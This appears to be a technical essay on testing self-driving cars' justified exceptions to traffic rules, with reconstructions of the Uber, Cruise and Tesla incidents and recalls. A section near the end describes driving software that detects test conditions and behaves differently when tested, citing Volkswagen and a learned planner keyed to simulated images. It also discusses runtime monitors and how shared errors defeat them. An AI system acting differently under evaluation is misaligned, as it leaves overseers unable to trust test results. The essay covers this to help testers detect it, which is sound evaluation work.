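Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company reported that its fix was complete, so a developer's report that an exception works is a weak basis for releasing it. An outside tester can check the exception by putting the car in scenes where it should break the rule and in nearly identical scenes where it should not. The tester needs to know the traffic rule, decide which emergencies justify breaking it, and have a way to present scenes to the car and record how it moves.

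### Paired scenarios

Suppose a developer's cars wait behind a double-parked van when the centre line is solid, but may cross the line to pass the van if an ambulance is stuck behind them. In the test scene, a raised traffic island beside the ambulance keeps it from pulling out, so the ambulance can't get through until the car moves.

A car that always crosses the line would also pass this test, so the tester runs the scene again without the ambulance and leaves everything else unchanged. The car should cross when the ambulance is present and wait when it is absent.

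Running both scenes with and without oncoming traffic gives four tests. The car should cross only in the one with an ambulance and a clear opposite lane. A car that never crosses gets three of the four right. So does a car that crosses for every ambulance without checking for oncoming traffic, and so does one that crosses whenever the opposite lane is clear. All three cars have a serious fault, so the tester should pass the exception only if the car gets all four tests right.

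IVASA (2026), a protocol for evaluating intelligent driving systems, already runs junction tests in pairs, one with an interfering vehicle and one without. But it scores each condition separately, so in the ambulance example a car that ignores oncoming traffic would get most of the marks.

### A test matrix for one exception

Each test below changes one fact in test 1.

| Test | Change | Correct response |
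|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: ambulance behind with siren and lights on, opposite lane clear | Cross, pass the van and return |
| 2 | No ambulance | Wait |
| 3 | The ambulance has its siren and lights off | Wait |
| 4 | A loudspeaker playing a siren replaces the ambulance | Wait |
| 5 | Oncoming car 120 metres away | Wait until it has gone by, then cross |
| 6 | Oncoming car 150 metres away | Cross |
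| 7 | A queue beyond the van leaves no gap to return to | Wait |
| 8 | A police car blocks the lane instead of the van | Wait for an officer's signal |
| 9 | A pedestrian steps out from in front of the van during the pass | Brake for the pedestrian |
| 10 | The van has its hazard lights on | Same as test 1 |

Tests 5 and 6 use distances on either side of 132 metres, the distance a six-second pass requires when the oncoming car travels at 14 metres per second. Test 9 checks that the exception suspends only the solid-line rule. Test 10 changes whether the parked van's hazard lights are on, which should make no difference, in case a learned planner relies on them to recognise a parked van.

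The tester should set the pass criteria before the first run. For test 1, the car might have to start crossing within 5 seconds of the ambulance stopping behind it, stay below 8 metres per second, and return to its lane within 3 seconds of passing the van. Doing each of the ten tests on three streets in four kinds of light and weather takes 120 runs.

Traffic law often gives no number to use as a pass mark. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles*, warn that even rules written in formal logic can contain vague terms and lack numerical values. A tester who supplies the missing definitions or numbers can change what the law means. For example, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) had to turn a Chinese rule on yellow lights into a formula for *LawBreaker*, a tool that searches for traffic-law violations. The law allows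 a car that has crossed the stop line to continue, but their formula requires a car at the line to be moving within two time steps, so a car that waits there out of caution counts as breaking the law.

The exception permits the car to cross the line but does not require it to. If the car waits behind the line in test 1, it fails to make way for the ambulance, but waiting there breaks no traffic rule. The tester should therefore record failures to use the exception separately from wrongful crossings.

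### Simulation and track tests

A tester can run thousands of scenes in simulation, including ones that would endanger people on a real street. These runs show how the planner responds to the scene it receives, but they may not test perception at all. When Sun and colleagues tested Baidu's Apollo, they gave it the true positions of all objects because its perception software was still in development. Their tests therefore could not have caught a failure to detect an ambulance.

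A simulator can also cause failures, for example through a delay between the simulator and the driving software. Sun and colleagues reran each failing test at least three times, but say they couldn't always rule out the simulator as the cause.

Some simulations replay recorded human drives, and a tester who treats the human's path as correct will penalise good exceptions that depart from it. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner nearly matched the human driver on 16 safety and regulatory rules but scored 10.1 percentage points lower on two rules that measure how closely the car follows the recorded path. Combining all 18 rules into one score would make the planner look worse partly because it chose a different valid path.

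On a test track, the tester can use the real car, its sensors and a real siren, but each run takes much longer than a simulated one. Track tests are most useful for checking the simulator. If the simulated car begins to cross 2 seconds after the ambulance arrives and the real car takes 6, the simulated ambulance may be too easy to detect. The tester then has to find the cause before relying on the other simulated results.

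### Searching for scenes that fail

A matrix contains only the problems its author thought of. Search software looks for others by changing a scene repeatedly and keeping the changes that bring the car closer to a failure. Suppose the car must return to its lane within 6 seconds and takes 4.5. The software moves the van, slows the oncoming car or adds rain. If one of these changes raises the time to 5.3 seconds, the software builds the next scenes from the changed scene. It stops when the car takes more than 6 seconds or the search reaches its limit.

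Sun and colleagues used this method on Apollo in 2022. They wrote 24 Chinese traffic laws in temporal logic and derived 82 ways of breaking them. Apollo broke 14 of the laws, and 173 of the generated tests ended in accidents. Apollo rushed through yellow lights and drove fast in heavy rain or fog. It also stayed behind a stationary vehicle at a junction after the light had turned green, which the researchers counted as a violation.

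The search itself contributed less than these totals suggest. On average across the published comparisons, it found 23 of the 82 kinds of violation in 420 tests, while random generation found 20 in the same number of tests.

Newer tools find more violations. *ROMAN* (2026) found an average of 56% more violations in Apollo than LawBreaker did, and at least one for every clause tested. It uses a language model to rate violations by severity and frequency. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to turn traffic laws into conditions for a scene. The tool triggered all ten types of violation tested in Apollo. The best earlier tool triggered nine, and the others triggered at most three.

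Search can also examine how automated cars affect each other. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports finding clearly more speeding and red-light violations in Apollo, and slightly more stop-sign violations, than an earlier tool did. Interaction matters for an emergency exception because two cars from the same fleet might both pull out for one ambulance and block each other.

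A person still has to examine what the software finds. *TARGET* (2023) tested seven driving systems in 284 scenarios based on 54 traffic rules and recorded 610 violations, collisions and other issues. Developers confirmed two, one of which matched an existing bug report. Many of the others may be real, but the total doesn't show how many.

Because the software searches specifically for violations, these counts are not failure rates. A search that finds no violations doesn't prove that the exception is safe, either. If the tester gives the software only the traffic law, it will report the correct crossing in test 1 as a violation. To check an exception, the tester should run one search for scenes where the car crosses without an ambulance and another for scenes where it waits although an ambulance is stuck and the opposite lane is clear.

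### Proofs and runtime monitors

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case that a description of the system allows. Suppose the trigger for the exception depends on eight yes-or-no conditions, such as "siren on" and "opposite lane clear". A program called a model checker can examine all 256 combinations of these conditions and the orders in which the conditions can change. It might find a problem that none of the ten tests in the matrix would reveal, such as the software having no instruction for the car if the ambulance turns off its siren while the car is beside the van.

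A second method, theorem proving, can cover quantities such as speed and distance. Manas and colleagues explain that it can guarantee that a car following the formal rules avoids certain outcomes under given assumptions. If a proof assumes that the sensors detect oncoming cars at 150 metres, it doesn't apply when thick fog shortens that range.

The formal rule may also differ from the law it is meant to represent, so a developer could prove that the car obeys an incorrect rule. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* proposes combining model checking with a test of whether the formal rule and the law are equivalent.

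Neural networks are much harder to verify. Manas and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-hard for systems that combine a network with logical rules, so no known method stays fast as the systems grow. Researchers therefore use approximations to check whether small changes in the input could alter the result. In practice, the developer of a learned planner can prove more about the trigger logic and the software around the network than about the network itself.

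A runtime monitor checks each plan before the car carries it out. For the ambulance exception, it could reject any plan that crosses the line without a detected ambulance, exceeds 8 metres per second, or doesn't end with the car back in its lane. It enforces these limits even in scenes nobody tested. To test the monitor, an engineer can bypass the planner and send the monitor faulty plans, along with good ones to make sure it doesn't block valid uses of the exception.

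A monitor helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous crossing in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and the monitor misses 1% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, a dangerous crossing gets through once in 100,000 encounters. But both may use the same list of detected objects. If they do, and 30% of the dangerous plans occur because an object is missing from that list, the monitor will miss all of those plans, and a dangerous crossing will get through about once in 3,300 encounters.

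### China's test of traffic-rule compliance

*Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025), from the Research Institute of Road Safety, describes a method that uses 12 driving tasks and 398 criteria. China is already using it to evaluate cars in a pilot project for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves within limits but need a driver ready to take over. The paper's published summary doesn't explain how to score a justified departure from a rule.

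The China Road Traffic Safety Association's standard for simulated tests, *Requirement and method of simulation test for compliance with traffic rules* (中国道路交通安全协会, 2025), is more explicit. It also has 12 tasks, including overtaking, yielding to emergency vehicles and obeying traffic police. Testers run each case at least three times. To pass, the car must break no traffic rule, cause no crash for which it is at least equally responsible, and create no unreasonable risk, for instance by braking hard needlessly.

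The standard doesn't allow for justified departures, so a car that swerves over a solid line to miss a pedestrian fails unless traffic law permits the swerve. In test 1 of the matrix, the car must both yield to the ambulance and stay behind the line, so it could fail whatever it does.

The April 2025 draft from the China Road Traffic Safety Association (中国道路交通安全协会) would have had traffic police judge disputed scenes, which might have allowed some justified departures from traffic rules. The final version leaves this out. It also no longer requires the car to obey traffic rules during a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car moves to a safe stop. It requires only that the manoeuvre create no unreasonable risk for others. But the general ban on violations still applies whenever the system is active, so it is unclear how much freedom this change gives the car.

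China may soon make a similar test compulsory. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules, reports that a mandatory standard for testing traffic-rule compliance entered public consultation on 3 September 2026. A draft traffic law would require automated vehicles to pass such a test when their manufacturer or importer applies for approval. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the same draft would also make manufacturers or importers responsible for violations while the system is active, unless they prove a defence.

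Manufacturers might be able to argue for an exception elsewhere in the approval process. *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a separate standard, in force from July 2027, combines tests with a review of the safety case. It would be better to test each declared exception in two scenarios, one where its conditions hold and one where they don't. The test could count the exception as compliance if the car uses it in the first scenario and follows the rule in the second.

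### How many trials are enough

Suppose the car meets 300 randomly chosen blocked lanes without making a wrongful crossing. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For $n$ independent trials without a failure, the upper bound $p$ on the failure rate satisfies

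$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To support a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the car fails once, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

The Chinese simulation standard requires at least three runs of each case. By the exact formula, three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Repeating a case three times helps to show that its result is reproducible, but doesn't show that failures are rare.

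Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a large fleet. If 4,000 cars each meet five blocked lanes a day, that rate means about two wrongful crossings a day. Track tests can't establish a much lower rate, because 30,000 trials of ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of 40-hour weeks. A hundred computers, each running one simulated trial a minute, could complete all 30,000 in five hours.

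The difficulty is that simulated trials are seldom independent. If neither the simulator nor the driving software contains any randomness, 300 runs of one scene amount to a single trial. Small variations add little, because a car that copes with a van 30 metres away will usually cope with one at 31 metres. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r},$$

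where $m$ is the number of variants of each basic scene and $r$ is the correlation between their results. With 300 runs made from ten basic scenes, $m$ is 30. If $r$ is 0.5, the runs are worth only about 19 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 15%.

All the trials also share the simulator's mistakes. If simulated sirens never echo off buildings, a million runs won't reveal that echoes make the car look for the ambulance in the wrong direction. A tester can reduce this problem by using many streets, ambulance designs and recorded sirens, and by having another team build scenes in a different simulator. The bound applies to real driving only if the scenes are also a random sample of the conditions the car will meet, so the tester has to leave scenes produced by search software out of the calculation.

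### Testing again after each update

An update can break an exception even if nobody changes the rule behind it. Sun and colleagues found that version 5.0 of Apollo violated 12 of the tested laws, while version 6.0 violated 14. In the same three kinds of scene, tests ending in accidents rose from 77 to 96. The researchers attribute this to the newer version's deep-learning model, which drove more aggressively than the older program. Waymo's school-bus fault also followed a change to prediction software, and emergency responders have reported that other improvements were lost.

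Engineers guard against this with regression testing, in which they run the old tests on every new version. For the school-bus fault, one of a pair of test scenes could show a city bus trying to pull out, and the other could show a school bus with its stop arm extended. The car should make way for the city bus and stay stopped for the school bus. Waymo's earlier software might well have passed both tests, so the company would have had to run them again on the August 2025 release to find the fault.

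Clean trials on an old version don't count towards the bound for a new one. To review fewer results, the tester can run both versions on the same 30,000 scenes and list those where the car's decision changed. If there are 40, a person can examine every one. The tester should also add new scenes for each version, because a developer can tune the software to a fixed set.

Changes to maps, detection thresholds or the instructions given to remote helpers can affect the exception, so they should also lead to new tests. The China Road Traffic Safety Association's standard bars any change to the driving system during testing and requires testers to record its version. A regulator can use that record to check whether a result applies to the software now on the road.

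### Software that recognises a test

A test is useful only if the car drives the same way when nobody is testing it. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using diesel software that detected emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

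Self-driving software could detect similar clues in a test track's location, a familiar pedestrian dummy or a simulator's unusually clean images. A developer could exploit these clues deliberately, but a learned planner could also come to depend on them by accident. For example, if nearly all the emergencies in its training were simulated, the planner might learn to cross a solid line only when the images look simulated.

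To detect this, the tester should use scenes the developer has never seen and change clues that should not matter, such as the dummy's appearance. The tester should also run some tests on public streets without warning the company. With the city's permission, a team could park a van in a quiet street, have a colleague order a robotaxi as an ordinary passenger, and have an ambulance follow it. If the car behaves differently on public streets than on the track, the tester should find out why before accepting the track results.

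Regulators can also check whether the software in the test car has the same digital fingerprint as the software in cars in service. This would expose a company that submits a special version for testing. It would not have exposed Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road.

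## Reconstructing a planner's decision after an incident

The most detailed public accounts of how planners handle emergencies come from investigations of crashes that killed or badly injured someone. Investigators can obtain logs, software and engineers' explanations that companies otherwise keep private. Recall filings are shorter, but they sometimes reveal a planner's rules before anyone has been injured.

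### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The automated system was driving, and the operator at the wheel was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched her label several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With every new label it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The planner still had a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds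 that path no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

Uber had a written rule for this. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. The software then followed three steps:

1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It gave the operator no alert.
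2. If the danger remained and braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

In Tempe, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

The third step has the strange effect of making the car brake less when it can't stop in time. If we ignore the delay and the jerk limit, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 28.6 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 29 metres ahead, the car brakes fully and stops. If the pedestrian is 28 metres ahead, the car slows only gradually and still has most of its original speed when it hits them, although full braking would have cut the impact speed to less than 3 metres per second.

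The published speeds also allow a rough estimate of how much each part of the rule mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 mph. But under the jerk limit, the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach that braking level, which was more time than it had before impact. Removing the delay but keeping the jerk limit would have achieved fairly little, because the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

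Uber delayed braking to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay can be reasonable in software under development, but concluded that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous. It gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

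Uber's reliance on an attentive operator was already public, but the details of the rule came out only when the NTSB released its findings in early November 2019 (KPBS, 2019), almost 20 months after Herzberg's death. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. A bystander could hardly have inferred the rule either, because it took effect only in the last moments before a likely crash.

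Uber later removed the delay, allowed full braking to soften a crash and raised the jerk limit to 20. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The company reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Cruise's pullover with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

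Cruise (2024) published two reports on the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They show that the second movement followed a rule for reaching a minimal risk condition. After a collision, the software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software detected a side impact, which led to an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to get the car out of traffic.

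The software misjudged the impact because the laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the car hit her, so the tracking data placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The map also had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where the rule allowed it to stay, but the mislabeling led the planner to try to find another place to stop.

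Exponent could rule out one plausible cause, that the software had stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person 0.3 seconds before impact. The collision rule treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, so this change in classification did not affect the response.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) identifies the case the software handled wrongly as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. A developer could fix that case alone, but the rule lacked a more general condition: after hitting someone, the car should stay where it is until it knows that the person is clear of it. In the notation used earlier for an officer's stop signal, this is

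$$G\big(\text{stopped after hitting someone} \rightarrow (\neg\text{move}\ W\ \text{person clear})\big).$$

Failing to detect anybody must not count as "person clear", because that would have allowed the car to move in San Francisco. The sensors should locate the person away from the car, or a human should confirm that the person is clear. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

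The software never recognised that a woman was trapped. The car stopped because her body resisted its movement and the wheels turned by different amounts, which the system treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The two analyses emphasise different aspects of the first impact. The car had to start braking 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid it, but sent the command 0.25 seconds before. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman, using the same reports, points out that the car had earlier sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, which he considers inconsistent with California's rule on approaching people in crosswalks. The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could collide, but checked only whether either would enter the car's own path.

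Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A tester would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate with 95% confidence. Testing with a dummy lying in front of the car would have been a much quicker way to look for the fault.

### Tesla's written exception for stop signs

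The rolling stop in Tesla's driver-assistance software, mentioned earlier, was a deliberate departure from traffic law. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form that manufacturers send to NHTSA for a recall, lists seven conditions:

- The function was enabled in the driver's chosen profile.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
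- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If all seven conditions held, the car went through at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, and if any failed, it stopped completely. An engineer probably wrote the speed as 2.5 metres per second, which equals 5.6 mph.

This is close to the public statement of exceptions proposed earlier, because it has a trigger and limits what the car may do. But "relevant", "near" and "sufficient" aren't defined numerically, so an inspector couldn't tell whether a cyclist 20 metres away should have made the car stop. The exception also lacked a good reason, because no collision was imminent, so it would fail D'Amato and colleagues' test for an emergency, and stopping would have delayed the driver by only a few seconds.

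Tesla released the function on 20 October 2020. It met with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. It filed the recall on 27 January, 15 months after the release. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

### Other recalls that expose planner logic

On 26 August 2025, a car operated by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, made a wide right turn, partly entered the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. TechCrunch's *Zoox issues software recall over lane crossings* reports that the company had found 62 lane crossings near intersections by 5 December, none of which led to a collision. The software recall covered 332 vehicles.

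Zoox (2025) reports that an update on 7 November dealt with only some of the events, and that another on 19 December targeted additional root causes. Several faults can produce the same crossing into the opposing lane. The software might not generate a tight enough turn, the penalty for entering the opposing lane might be too low, or an exception for clearing a junction might switch on too readily. An investigator would need the rejected trajectories to tell these faults apart.

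An earlier Zoox recall resembles the Cruise case. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes cars that could lose track of a person lying right beside them and then drive off. This could happen when the cars were stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. Zoox had a separate impact detector that alerted remote staff, which offers some protection to a person the car has hit, but someone who fell beside a stopped car would not set it off.

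On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA (2026) wrote that the software may "slow and then drive into standing water". The slowing suggests that the software had detected something but did not treat the water as impassable. If so, the fault lay at least partly in the value the planner assigned to continuing, not only in perception.

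Some companies reveal much more in their filings than others. Tesla listed all seven conditions in the space for the cause of the defect. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) has only "NR", for "not reported", in that space, and Waymo left it blank in its filings on both the flood and the freeway construction zones. Useful information may still appear elsewhere. Waymo admitted in its description of the construction-zone defect that its cars had wrongly prioritized other freeway hazards, and Cruise gave its explanation in its longer report.

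Recall filings also cover only behaviour that a company or NHTSA has judged to be a safety defect, so they leave out any exception that both consider safe, however often the cars use it.

### Rebuilding the decision

An investigator should first preserve the complete log, the exact software version, the map, the settings, and any messages to and from remote staff. The Cruise case shows why the map should be preserved. An independent record is also valuable. In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's log with data from Volvo's control modules and found that the two records matched on how the car had moved.

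The investigator next reconstructs what the car perceived. For each moment, they compare the camera images with the software's list of objects, including their labels, positions and predicted paths. Exponent did this frame by frame during a multi-day inspection at Cruise. A side camera captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs until the car's final stop, but the software never classified or tracked them after the impact.

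The investigator then lists the candidate trajectories and their scores. The public record is weakest on this step. The NTSB's timeline gives the plan that Uber's car was following but no scores for the alternatives, and the public copy of Exponent's report has most of its planning section blacked out. If a learned planner never computes scores, the investigator can shift the scene slightly, for instance by moving the pedestrian half a metre at a time, and find where the decision changes.

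The investigator then replays the recorded data through the same software, first without changing anything. If this run doesn't reproduce the original decision, the replay is missing something, such as the exact timing of the sensor data. In later runs, the investigator changes one fact at a time. The recorded data are valid only until the car does something different, because a car that brakes earlier would see the rest of the scene from different positions. From then on, the investigator needs a simulation.

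The replays can separate four kinds of fault. Recalls provide fairly pure examples of the first two. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers cars that might not detect heavy smoke, and Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) covers cars that could mispredict how articulated vehicles would move.

| Fault | Change to make in the replay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Give the planner the true objects and positions | Zoox and heavy smoke |
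| Prediction | Replace the predicted paths with what others actually did | Cruise and articulated vehicles |
| Objective | Correct the objects and paths, then vary the weights or priorities | Waymo's priorities near construction zones |
| Exception | Switch the exception off, or correct the facts that trigger it | Uber's one-second delay |

A crash can have several of these causes. In Tempe, the perception system gave Herzberg the wrong labels, the prediction system discarded her earlier positions, and the emergency rule then delayed braking. An investigator could replay the Cruise crash once with a frontal impact and once with a correct map. Exponent's account implies that the car should have stayed still in both replays, but the public version doesn't include such a test.

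Companies often change too much at once when they replay an incident. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and braked in time. The new version had different detection, prediction and emergency rules, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. It also doesn't test the new emergency rule, because from that distance the car needed to brake at only about 2.5 metres per second squared, far below the level Uber had defined as an emergency.

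### Whether recorder data are enough

Recorders that meet California's 30-second minimum, or the UN's proposed 7 seconds on either side of an event, may store much less than a developer's own log.

Neither the UN window nor the California minimum would have covered the whole Cruise crash. The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the car hit her, and the car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. The UN window would have missed both moments. The California minimum would have covered the approach but not the dragging, which happened after the collision. The choice of window can change how a crash appears even when all the footage is genuine. For example, Cruise showed journalists a video that ended just before its car hit the pedestrian.

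| Step | What the investigator needs | Is a required recorder enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Full log, software version, map and settings | Only for the seconds it covers |
| Rebuild perception | Sensor data and the software's list of objects | Partly, since images alone do not show how the software interpreted them |
| List the options | Candidate trajectories and scores | No |
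| Replay the decision | Sensor data, map and the same software | No, because the developer has the software |
| Separate the faults | Results from all the earlier steps | Only in the simplest cases |

A recorder that saves data only after a collision would have kept nothing from Tesla's rolling stops or Zoox's wide turns. Regulators could require cars to save a log whenever an exception switches on, including the options the planner rejected. These logs would cover justified uses of an exception as well as crashes, and the files would be small if they left out the raw images.

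Even a short recording helps check the company's own log. Volvo's modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, but Uber could not have altered the car's speed in its log without creating a mismatch with Volvo's recording.

### Access, speed and publication

| Case | Who examined the system | Time until the public explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | NTSB, with data from Uber and Volvo | Almost 20 months after the crash | Uber removed the delay and allowed braking to soften a crash |
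| Cruise, San Francisco | Cruise and firms it hired | One month for the recall, under four for the full reports | Cruise changed its collision detection so that the car would have stayed still |
| Tesla, rolling stop | Tesla, after meetings with NHTSA | 15 months after release | Tesla disabled the function |
| Zoox, lane crossings | Zoox, in discussion with NHTSA | About four months after the first event | Zoox issued two software updates |
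| Waymo, flooded road | Waymo | Under two weeks | Waymo changed its operations the same day |

The NTSB's investigation was the slowest, but it produced the clearest account of an emergency rule. The NTSB had no client to protect, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation, so the NTSB still depended on Uber to explain its software.

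Cruise's reports came out sooner, but the firms that wrote them were working for the company. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Its clients included both Cruise and GM, and Stanford CIS points out that the Quinn Emanuel report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied and could not guarantee that the data were complete. A judge at California's utilities commission had ordered Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to a settlement motion, so publication wasn't entirely voluntary.

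Without such pressure, officials may not learn even the basic facts. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions, but connection problems probably disrupted the playback in three of the meetings, and nobody from the company mentioned the dragging in those meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

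A recall can also address only part of what investigators are examining. NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, including those in crosswalks. The recall changed only what the cars did after a collision, so it did not resolve whether they should have been speeding up towards a person still crossing.
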